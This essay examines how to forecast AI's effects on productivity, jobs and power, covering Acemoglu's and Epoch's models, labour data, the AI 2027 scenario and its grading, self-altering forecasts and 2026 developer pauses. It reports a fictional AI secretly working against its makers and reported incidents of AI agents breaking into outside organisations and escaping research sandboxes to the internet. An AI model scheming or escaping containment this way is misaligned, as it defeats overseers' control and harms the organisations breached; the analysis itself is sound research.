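Economists can also build a forecast from assumptions about individual tasks. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is a useful example because the main calculation needs only multiplication. It estimates the effect of AI on *total factor productivity*, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. With rounded numbers, the steps are:

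1. **Tasks affected.** AI could help with tasks that account for about 20 per cent of the economy.
2. **Speed of adoption.** Within ten years, firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 per cent of those, so the affected share is 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 per cent.
3. **Cost saved per task.** In experiments, AI cut labour costs by about 27 per cent. Labour is a little over half of the total cost of such tasks, so the total saving is about 15 per cent.
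4. **Effect on the economy.** Productivity rises by 0.046 × 0.15, or about 0.7 per cent over ten years.

That is about 0.07 percentage points a year. American productivity has recently grown by about 1 per cent a year, so growth would rise to about 1.07 per cent, a change few people would notice.

Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of systems that are now several generations old, so his result is more useful as a historical estimate than as a forecast for 2026. His formula multiplies its inputs. Doubling the number of tasks AI could help with, the share of those tasks for which firms adopt it, and the saving would therefore make the gain eight times as large, or about 5.5 per cent over ten years (0.54 points a year).

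Other economists have reached similar numbers. According to Karger and colleagues' review of earlier research, Aghion and Bunel (2024) estimated that AI would add between 0.5 and 1.3 points a year, depending on how quickly firms adopt it and how many tasks they can profitably automate. Moderately more optimistic assumptions about three inputs are enough to raise the estimate from 0.07 to 0.5, even without superhuman machines.

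Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, built a very different model called GATE. *GATE: An Integrated Assessment Model for AI Automation* (2025), by Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, describes a loop in which investors pay for chips and AI research. This spending gives AI more computing power and makes it use that power more efficiently, so it can do a larger share of the economy's tasks. Output then rises, and investors spend some of it on more chips and research. With assumptions that favour automation, the model's economy can grow much faster than any group in the Karger study expected.

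A simple calculation shows why the share of tasks that AI can do matters so much. Suppose the economy needs every kind of task in fixed proportions. AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work completely, at negligible cost, and the people who did that work move to the remaining tasks. Output can then grow to at most

1 / (1 − *f*)

times its old level. If *f* is 0.046, as in Acemoglu's second step, the limit is a one-off gain of about 5 per cent. If AI does half of the work, output can double, and if it does 90 per cent, output can become ten times as large. In each case growth eventually stops, because people can't do the remaining tasks any faster.

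If AI and robots can do everything, that limit disappears. Suppose 100 dollars' worth of chips and machines produces 40 dollars' worth of goods a year. Their owners reinvest 20 dollars, and 5 dollars' worth of equipment wears out. The stock of machines grows by 15 per cent, and so does output. The next year there are more machines to build machines, so growth can continue at that rate until something else runs out, such as land or energy.

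Most of the gap between the two models therefore comes from two assumptions. Acemoglu fixed the share of tasks AI would take over in ten years, while in GATE that share keeps rising as computing power grows. Acemoglu also based his savings estimate on experiments in which AI helped people work faster, whereas in GATE, AI can do the work instead of people, so adding chips is like adding workers. Someone who thinks the last tenth of tasks will be very hard to automate could accept much of GATE's reasoning and still expect growth to slow.

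Both models predict that AI will make the economy more productive, but that direction is easy to predict, and it doesn't tell us what happens to wages. Karger and colleagues describe a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18 per cent a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains.

Neither model includes separate developers, but their assumptions depend on what developers do. Suppose a worker does a task for 10 dollars and running an AI system to do it costs 2 dollars. If several developers compete, the price might fall to about 2 dollars, and customers would save 8 dollars. A developer with no rivals could charge 9.50 dollars and keep most of the saving for its shareholders. If firms switched to AI at either price, productivity would rise by the same amount, but the effect on inequality would differ. In practice, fewer firms would switch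 to save 50 cents, so productivity would rise less at the higher price.

This suggests that leaving out the developers does less harm to a forecast of productivity than to a forecast of who gets the money.

### What the early data show

AI is spreading quickly among American firms, but from a low level. The Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026) cite figures from the same Census Bureau question, which show the share of firms using AI rising from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. If the share kept rising by half a point a month, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years.

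Those figures don't measure how much each firm uses AI. A bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot counts as one user, and so does a bank that has automated its whole call centre. The share of working hours in which people use generative AI would be more informative. Karger and colleagues estimate that it was 3.35 per cent in 2024. Economists expected it to be 10.1 per cent in 2030, or 24.2 per cent with rapid progress.

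Using AI also doesn't always save time. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which METR gave experienced programmers the AI tools of early 2025. The programmers took 19 per cent longer than without AI, but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown may well have disappeared. The experiment is still a good reason not to estimate Acemoglu's third step by asking people how much time they save.

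The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. By June 2026 the gap had grown to 19 per cent, the figure cited by the third AI100 panel. Older workers in the same occupations were much less affected.

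Other evidence makes it less certain that AI is the cause. According to Karger and colleagues' review, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar fall among young people in Denmark, but it was no larger in firms that had adopted generative AI than one would expect from firms that hadn't. If AI were replacing junior staff, the fall would probably be larger in the firms that had adopted it. Something else, such as weaker demand for software, might have reduced hiring everywhere.

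The Danish result means that the American gap isn't enough to prove that AI is replacing young workers, but it doesn't rule that out. A firm that adopts AI might take customers from one that doesn't, and the second firm might then stop hiring. Comparing the two firms would miss that effect or even make AI appear to increase hiring.

Davis (2026), an economist at the Dallas Fed, found that employment in industries highly exposed to AI had grown more slowly than elsewhere since late 2022, but that wages there hadn't fallen. Perhaps this is because firms now want fewer beginners and more experienced people. Gimbel and colleagues (2025), at Yale's Budget Lab, found little change in the overall mix of occupations.

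Even if AI caused the whole 19 per cent gap, the effect on total employment could be small. Suppose a quarter of workers aged 22 to 25 would normally be in the most exposed occupations. A 19 per cent shortfall in those occupations would be less than 5 per cent of the age group's jobs, and many of the people affected may have found other work. The economists in the Karger study expected unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 to be 9.5 per cent in 2030, or 11 per cent with rapid progress, which is within its historical range. A shortage of junior programming jobs would be consistent with that forecast if the people who would have taken them became electricians instead.

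So far the data fit a wide range of forecasts, from Acemoglu's to the rapid scenario's first few years. They also come from a period in which several developers competed and firms could easily switch between them, so they can't show what would happen if one developer pulled far ahead.

### Asking the same questions about different leaders

Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters more conditional questions, such as how AI would develop under different investments or diplomatic agreements. A researcher could extend this to developers by repeating each forecast question in the Karger questionnaire for every company that might be in the lead.

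She would first have to define the leader, for example as the developer whose best model scores highest on a named test at the end of 2029. Respondents would give each candidate, including "somebody else", a probability of leading. They would then give low, middle and high forecasts of growth, the labour force and wealth inequality in 2035 under each possible leader. From these answers she could calculate the actor share of variance for each outcome.

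A simple conditional question could mislead her, though. If a Chinese developer leads in 2029, American limits on chip exports have probably failed, and there may have been a trade war. A respondent might forecast lower American growth for those reasons and not because of anything the developer would do. Jones and Olken avoided a similar problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or an accident, and the questionnaire could borrow their idea. Respondents could imagine that two developers are level in January 2029, with AI progress following the rapid scenario, until a fire destroys one developer's largest data centre and puts the other a year ahead. They would forecast the economy twice, once for a fire at each developer.

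Each respondent should answer both versions. If the researcher split the 69 economists into two groups and asked each group about one leader, she would mostly measure how optimistic the groups happened to be. Economists' own expectations for the labour force in 2050 have a spread of about 4.2 points. With groups of 34 and 35, chance alone would give the difference between the group averages a spread of about 1 point. She couldn't reliably detect an effect smaller than 2 points, which is nearly half the difference between slow and rapid AI progress.

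Asking the same person twice removes that noise, but people who see two questions side by side may assume the answers should differ. The researcher could check for this by including two leaders that should produce the same forecast, such as imaginary companies with the same owners, products and rules. If respondents gave different forecasts for those, she would know roughly how much of the other differences to ignore.

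She would also need to calculate the actor share for each respondent before averaging. Suppose all respondents give companies A and B equal chances of leading. Half think the labour force will shrink by 2 points if A leads and by 6 if B does, and the other half think the reverse. The average forecast is a fall of 4 points whichever company leads, even though every respondent thinks the leader matters. Each respondent's variance between leaders is 4. If their forecast for a given leader has a standard deviation of 4 points, the variance within leaders is 16, and the actor share is 4/20, or 20 per cent.

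In that case a government would learn that the choice of leader matters, but not which company to prefer.

All of this would still measure beliefs. In 2035, the researcher could score the forecasts for the developer that had actually led, but not those for the others, because nobody would see what they would have done if they had led. She could learn a little more by running a shorter version every six months, with outcomes that developers can change quickly, such as the price of a standard amount of AI work or whether the public can use the best model. If the lead changed hands several times, she could check whether respondents had correctly predicted what each new leader would do. She would have to start while several developers were still close enough to overtake each other.

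## Scenarios that include the developers, and forecasts that change behaviour

A *scenario* is a story that follows one possible future step by step, in enough detail for readers to ask whether each step would lead to the next. The economists in the Karger study could forecast growth for 2030 without deciding which company would lead in AI. Someone writing a scenario about the same years has to decide, because somebody in the story must own the data centres, know what the newest system can do, and choose whether to release it.

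Surveys make that question easy to avoid. A respondent can predict that AI will do most office work by 2030, that unemployment will hardly change and that no government will intervene, and nobody will ask her how all three could happen together. If she combined them in one scenario, she would have to explain what the former office workers were doing instead and why no politician was trying to win their votes.

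But a detailed story, like the bottom row of the earlier table of forecasts about AI and work, is unlikely to come true in full. If it has 20 steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the chance that all 20 happen is only 12 per cent. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, accepts this but thinks working out a specific story is still valuable, even if it is unlikely.

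### A story about OpenBrain

Lifland published that scenario, AI 2027, in April 2025 with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and three others. They wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and started again. They also held about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and received comments from more than 100 people.

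For 2025 and 2026, the writers mostly extended existing trends in computing power and test scores. In the story's 2027, AI systems start to do most of the research that improves AI. The writers were much less sure about this part and thought it could happen about five times faster or slower.

The leading company in AI 2027 is OpenBrain, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors invented so that they could include a leading developer without singling out a real company or predicting which one will lead. They put its American rivals three to nine months behind it. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is also invented. Readers can see how much power the leader would have, but not how any real company would use it. For example, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive and backs off because the staff protest, but staff at a real company might have kept quiet.

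The early social effects are fairly mild. In late 2026 the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, people who can manage teams of AIs earn a lot of money, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. By July 2027 companies have nearly stopped hiring new programmers, and a tenth of Americans consider an AI a close friend.

In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. Somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The government responds by putting some of its officials on a joint committee with the company's leaders. The worried researchers ask this committee to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

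### Ten votes

AI 2027 then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the "slowdown" ending it votes 6–4 to slow down, so two members changing their votes would turn one ending into the other.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| **Jobs** | AI replaces almost everyone | AI replaces almost everyone |
| **Economic growth** | Extremely fast | Extremely fast |
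| **People without work** | Receive a luxurious basic income | Receive a generous basic income or do makeshift government jobs |
| **Wealth** | Early investors become trillionaires | Billionaires become trillionaires and inequality soars |
| **Control of the AIs** | Nobody has it, though officials think they do | A committee of executives and officials |
| **Humanity in 2030** | AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons | Survives and starts to settle the solar system |

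The first four rows hardly differ. The passage in which people lose their jobs but are happy about it is almost identical in both endings, apart from the date and the name of the AI. A forecaster who believed the story could therefore predict employment without knowing anything about the committee, but she couldn't predict whether anyone would survive.

As with Critch's three stories, this agreement is not evidence about the real world. Kokotajlo and his co-authors first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control. They also say the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers could make AI safe.

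If those assumptions might fail, the vote would explain less of the uncertainty about survival than the table suggests. Suppose votes to continue and to slow down are equally likely, and humanity's chance of survival is 20 per cent after a vote to continue and 60 per cent after a vote to slow down, or 40 per cent overall. Counting survival as 1 and extinction as 0, the total variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The variance between the two votes is 0.2² = 0.04, so the actor share is only 17 per cent. Yet a vote to slow down triples the chance of survival, which shows that the actor share can be small even when actors have a very large effect on whether an event happens.

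In the slowdown ending, the government merges the leading American AI projects, and control passes to a committee of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The committee then faces a second decision, whether to eventually give up its power or keep it for good. AI 2027 leaves the outcome open. It mentions several things that could affect the decision, such as members who believe in democracy and could warn Congress, or members who fear that a more open government would discover their past crimes. These are facts about particular people, which trends in computing power would not help anyone predict.

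### How the first year turned out

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the quantities that could be measured had progressed at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, two years of the story would take about three. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew as expected. Counting each prediction equally gives an average of 75 per cent, but Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average the categories so that computing power doesn't dominate.

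Some of the comparisons were these:

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Flaws in the programming test may partly explain the low score. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited the 27.6 per cent of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of those had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16 per cent of the whole set, so a model that solved every problem could have scored less than 85 per cent.

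Another measure, the length of programming tasks that AI could complete, grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the writers' model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they had published, which contained an error.

The story never says which real company OpenBrain represents, so the graders had to choose one for each measure. They took the revenue from OpenAI and the programming score from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. A reader objected in the comments that no company was clearly in the lead any more, because different companies were ahead at different things. This objection matters more than a test score that arrives later than forecast, since the plot depends on one company having enough of a lead for its committee to decide what happens.

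AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. If OpenBrain's committee paused work for six weeks, the company would lose its lead to an American rival. A vote at OpenBrain alone would therefore settle much less than it would without such close competitors.

The forecasts have also changed. AI 2027 now carries a note that 2027 was the writers' most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. In July 2025, changes to their model delayed its median date for an AI that could outperform the best programmers by 1.5 years. After the grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the story's explosive stage would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030, allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

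Revenue and valuations have continued to follow the 2025 pattern. In the story, the leading company earns $55 billion a year and is worth $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026. In August 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was already above the story's figure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. But in September, OpenAI was seeking a valuation only a little over half the story's, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*.

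### Did the social predictions do as well?

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace too, but few of these were about society. One of the few, that AI assistants that order food or manage a budget would struggle to become popular, was right. Others were already true in April 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that one of those was easy to predict. The section on 2025 contains almost nothing about wages, inequality or elections, so good marks for that year are very weak evidence that the writers can foresee such things.

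The predictions for late 2026 are a better test. The predicted turmoil among junior software engineers fits the fall in young people's employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured, though AI may not have caused all of that fall. The claim that AI takes some jobs and creates others could hardly turn out to be false. In the story, the stock market also rises by 30 per cent in 2026, which anyone will be able to check in January 2027.

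Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in 2021, gives a little more evidence. *Introducing AI 2027* reviews its accuracy, but the review isn't independent, because it appeared on the blog of Scott Alexander, who rewrote the 2027 story in a livelier style. Kokotajlo correctly predicted American limits on chip exports to China, though he expected them in mid-2024 and they came in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and that also happened in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen.

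He was right about the direction of the technology, though too cautious about some dates, but he got the direction of propaganda wrong. One failure doesn't prove that social predictions are harder, but Pool found the same difficulty with the telephone. Someone who knows that a machine can write a thousand political messages a minute still doesn't know how many voters will read or believe them.

### Scenarios of slower change

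The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a very different view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. Like Sarma and colleagues, they separate invention from adoption, and they expect adoption to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. They also expect more and more of people's work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results.

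Their essay differs from Kokotajlo's story as much in who makes the decisions as in how fast things change. If a hospital has to test an AI system, train its nurses and satisfy its insurer before using it, then the pace of change in medicine will depend on the decisions of thousands of hospitals, whose differences could largely average out. In the story, AI improves so fast that ten people on one committee decide before most hospitals have noticed. How much the actors matter therefore depends on the speed of progress, so a forecaster can't settle the first question before considering the second.

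Even in a slow world, some decisions could have large effects. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about inequality and concentrated power, and a company that provides the AI for most of those hospitals could affect them all at once by raising its price.

Some slower scenarios also assume that AI itself will stop improving. In "Plateau", a story in *Advanced AI possible futures* by the European think tank CFG, AI in 2026 still fumbles basic reasoning and American investment has stalled. By 2027, small, cheap models that run on local computers are becoming more important. This scenario already looks wrong, since Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about 725 billion dollars on capital projects in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Narayanan and Kapoor's view has held up better because it depends only on slow adoption, which could continue however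 capable the models become.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that forecasts about AI and jobs diverge because they depend on many things that are hard to predict. These include how fast AI improves, how fast firms adopt it, how well it can replace workers, and how easily firms and workers adapt. It also lists the price and accessibility of the models, which the developers partly control.

One way to choose between scenarios is to look for early signs of each. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, wrote three scenarios about AI and the rivalry between the United States and China. According to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future*, they broke these into checkable short-term questions, such as how much the two countries would trade and how much the Defense Department would spend on AI grants. About 1,000 volunteers could then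 forecast the answers, and their early forecasts favoured the two outcomes with rising tension and more military spending on AI.

The method works only if the scenarios differ early enough. A scenario in which AI replaces most workers and one in which it replaces few might both begin with young programmers struggling to find a job. Each early sign has to be much more likely in one scenario than in another. If rising military spending has a probability of 0.8 in the first scenario and 0.7 in the second, seeing it should raise an undecided person's probability for the first scenario only from 0.5 to 0.53.

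### Playing the developers

Researchers can let people act out many stories instead of writing one themselves. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies and decide what to research, what to regulate and whom to trust. Facilitators decide the results, and dice help to decide how the game ends. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played over four years.

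In game after game, races between teams made the world less stable, companies' interests clashed with those of their governments, and avoiding a catastrophe depended on cooperation between countries. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them last. Whether an agreement survived varied between games, as did the crisis that upset everyone's plans. If the real world worked the same way, a forecaster could predict a race and an attempt at a treaty without knowing who would be in power, but would need to know much more to predict whether the treaty would hold.

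The 43 games are not 43 independent pieces of evidence, because they share a set of rules and the people who sign up for a game about AI races probably expect one. If the rules give players an advantage for developing AI first, they may race because of the scoring system. If these shared features give the results of any two games a correlation of 0.5, the formula for correlated actors implies that averaging all 43 reduces the variance only about as much as averaging two independent games would.

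Even an unlimited number of games would show only what happens in games. A player who loses doesn't go bankrupt, answer to voters or fear for her children, so she may take risks that a real president would refuse. She may also be more careful than a president because she knows the facilitators are watching. The facilitators' beliefs also affect the results when they decide whether a daring plan succeeds. Since Kokotajlo and his co-authors used tabletop exercises to write their scenario, a race in their story and a race in such games may partly reflect the same assumptions.

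Researchers can still use games to test how much one person matters, which they can't do with history. They could run the same game 20 times with the same rules and starting position, changing only who plays the chief executive of the leading company. If the endings varied much more between people in that role than between repeated games with the same person, the choice of person would matter a lot, at least within the game.

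### Forecasts that change their own chances

Governments and companies can read published forecasts before they act, whereas players in a game can't read the report on it before they play. A *self-altering forecast* is a published forecast that changes the behaviour it describes, and so its own chance of being right. For example, a newspaper's forecast of a petrol shortage can cause one by prompting drivers to fill their tanks, while its forecast of a traffic jam can prevent the jam if some drivers stay at home. Sarma and colleagues list this effect among the limitations of AI forecasting.

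One might conclude that nobody can publish a correct forecast about people who read forecasts. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that this doesn't follow. Suppose a forecaster predicts what share of law firms will stop hiring trainees because of AI. Without a forecast, 60 per cent would. But the higher the published forecast *p*, the harder the profession works to save the traineeships, so that the outcome is

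0.6 − 0.5*p*.

If she ignores the reaction and publishes 0.6, the share of firms that stop hiring is only 0.3. If she publishes 0.3, the share is 0.45. But if she publishes 0.4, the share is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which matches her forecast.

Such a number exists whenever the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The outcome is a share between 0 and 1, so it can't be below her forecast if she publishes 0 or above it if she publishes 1. There must therefore be some forecast from 0 to 1 that equals the outcome it produces.

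To calculate the number, she has to know how people will react, which the theorem doesn't show. In this example she could also find it by trial and error, if she could keep revising her forecast before anyone acted irreversibly. Starting from 0.6 and publishing each predicted outcome as her next forecast, she would get 0.3, 0.45, 0.375 and 0.4125, each closer to 0.4. If people's reactions moved the outcome by more than one point for each point she changed the forecast, each revision would take her further from the right number.

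A correct forecast can also have changed the outcome. This one saved the training schemes at a fifth of the firms, since 40 per cent of firms stopped hiring instead of 60. Comparing only the forecast with the result would not reveal that effect.

### One decisive reader

Now suppose that one minister decides how to respond to a forecast of the share of firms that will stop hiring. If the forecast is 0.5 or higher, she pays firms to keep their trainees, and the share is only 0.2. If the forecast is lower, she does nothing, and the share is 0.6. No published forecast can therefore be correct. The closest is one just below 0.5, which is wrong by about 0.1.

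The problem largely disappears when many decision-makers replace the single minister. For example, 10,000 town councils could each save an equal share of the traineeships, with each council acting if the forecast reaches a threshold it has chosen. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecast of *p* leads to an outcome very close to 0.6 − 0.4*p*, so a forecast of about 0.43 comes true. No council can change the outcome by more than 0.00004. But if every council's threshold is exactly 0.5, they act like a single minister, and again no forecast is correct. Averaging over many decisions can therefore allow a forecast to be accurate even when people react to it, but here too it works less well when the decisions are correlated.

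A reader whose response changes the outcome can make even its direction impossible to predict. Suppose the minister reads a forecast that unemployment will rise, and starts a job programme big enough to make it fall. If she reads instead that unemployment will fall, she does nothing and it rises, so either forecast turns out wrong once she has read it.

The forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting that unemployment will rise if the minister does nothing and fall if she starts the programme. Both parts of this conditional forecast can be right whatever she decides. It is also more useful to the minister, who wants to know what her programme would do and presumably doesn't need a forecast of her own decision.

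Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should decide in advance which events would make them reconsider their plans, such as an AI completing software projects lasting several weeks without help. A government that reacts only to measured results doesn't react to forecasts, so a forecast no longer changes the government behaviour it has to predict. But the government has to wait for those results, which may be too late if the technology is dangerous.

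### Who has listened so far

Rodriguez and Cox write that millions of people read Kokotajlo's AI scenario, including the American vice president, JD Vance. An interviewer later asked Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes him as saying he didn't know, because China might not pause too and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Gyges concludes that the scenario completely failed to make Vance take a pause seriously.

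The interview can't show what Vance would have said if he had never read AI 2027. But the story gives some support to his worry, because OpenBrain loses its lead when it slows down and China keeps going. A reader could reasonably conclude that the main danger is either a reckless AI company or falling behind China.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors deny that they were trying to bring about the scenario in *AI 2027*, writing in a footnote, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" In July 2026 his team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes the future they would prefer. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they want a deal between the major powers for a "verified slowdown", with several companies in several countries developing superintelligence slowly and openly. If governments took this advice and superintelligence arrived in 2040, the timeline in *AI 2027* would look far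 too early. But that would not be a fair test of the scenario, just as the small number of nuclear states is not a fair test of Kennedy's warning.

Developers also react to their own forecasts. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach the highest level of risk in its safety rules, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. Rules like these deliberately set thresholds, so a slightly higher estimate of the risk can stop a project that a slightly lower one would have allowed to continue. An outsider forecasting the release date therefore faces a developer that reacts somewhat as the minister does.

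Forecasts have also helped to create developers. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost definitely impossible, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the two men and others founded in December 2015. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started in 2021, gives a similar reason in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be among those at the frontier.

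Calling a development inevitable can help to make it happen. Suppose the chance that somebody builds AGI by 2035 is 0.3 if companies expect their rivals to hold back and 0.8 if they expect them to race. If they race whenever the published forecast is at least 0.5, either 0.3 or 0.8 would be a correct forecast. A forecaster who publishes 0.8 helps to cause the race that makes her forecast correct. She may be honest and score well for years, but nobody could tell from her record that 0.3 would have been just as accurate.

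In AI 2027, the technology industry and the intelligence agencies tell Congress that AGI is inevitable and that America has to be first. If enough people believe AGI is inevitable, the need to be first becomes a reason to hurry. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of the race, splitting the same resources among more companies would also bring AGI sooner, so every founder who joins because the others won't stop may make the forecast come true earlier.

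Altman may still have been right. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, and its researchers published the design behind today's chatbots in 2017, so somebody would probably have built powerful AI without OpenAI, though perhaps several years later. "Inevitable" can mean that something will happen eventually or that it will happen soon whatever anyone does, and the evidence for the first claim is often much better. After biologists cloned a sheep in 1996, many people expected a cloned baby within a few years, but thirty years later there is no confirmed case. Many countries banned human cloning, and few people stood to gain much from breaking the ban, whereas a company that gives up on AI may leave hundreds of billions of dollars to its rivals.

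## When a few developers decide

Altman assumed that developers could replace one another when he told Musk that somebody would build powerful AI anyway. Test scores are one way to check that assumption, at least for what the systems can do.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026. Those models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks.

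This figure counts models, and a company keeps the lead when its new model overtakes its old one. By the scores Epoch AI used in September 2026, the leading company changed nine times between February 2024 and June 2026, but only among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI led for about 80 per cent of that time, and Google led twice, for 16 and 23 days.

Some of these changes are too small to trust. Claude Fable 5 is 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro in the September scores, but it was 0.3 points below in the scores used for the count of 17.

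How long rivals take to match the leader is probably a better test. OpenAI set ten records between September 2024 and April 2026, and the September scores show that rivals have matched or beaten all ten. The first rival to do so took between 42 and 216 days, with a median of 108. Removing OpenAI's models from the list would therefore typically delay each level of ability by about three and a half months.

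Others are only slightly further behind. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored 157.3 in July 2026, a level OpenAI had passed just over four months earlier. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and by 14 months at most.

The record score has risen in nearly a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. A forecaster can extend that line without predicting who will set the next record.

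The start of the line fits her view less well. Older kinds of model had improved by only 6 points a year, and the faster trend began when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese developer DeepSeek passed o1-mini's score 130 days later, so perhaps others would soon have found the method without OpenAI. But DeepSeek may have been quick because OpenAI had already shown that the method worked. We can't tell from the index how long the slower trend would have lasted without OpenAI.

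Two systems with the same score can still differ in price, in which requests they refuse and in who can use them. A rival that catches up in three months can replace the leader for programming help, but it may have different rules about helping the police identify protesters.

Although the lead has passed between companies, Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 came from the United States. One government therefore has authority over all the companies that have led since then.

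### What the companies paused

In the second half of 2026, the two developers that had set most of the records held back some of their work. This is the closest thing so far to a test of whether developers have any choice about how fast they develop AI.

OpenAI acted first, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It stopped running its frontier models on research computers for some tasks in which they could execute code. It also paused *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen and attack its own research systems and to expand monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

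The pause was partial. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that smaller training runs and tests were continuing while the largest planned ones stayed on hold. According to OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (September 2026), its largest run restarted on 28 August. The company wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures.

Anthropic had similar trouble. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic said in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

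On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

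OpenAI paused again eight days later because of another escape, not because of the essay. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some of them reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on.

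On 15 September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need a shared slowdown, but mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Meta had privately done something quite similar to what Amodei supported, even though it disagreed with him in public. A forecaster who relied on chief executives' statements about pacing would have expected the two companies to differ more.

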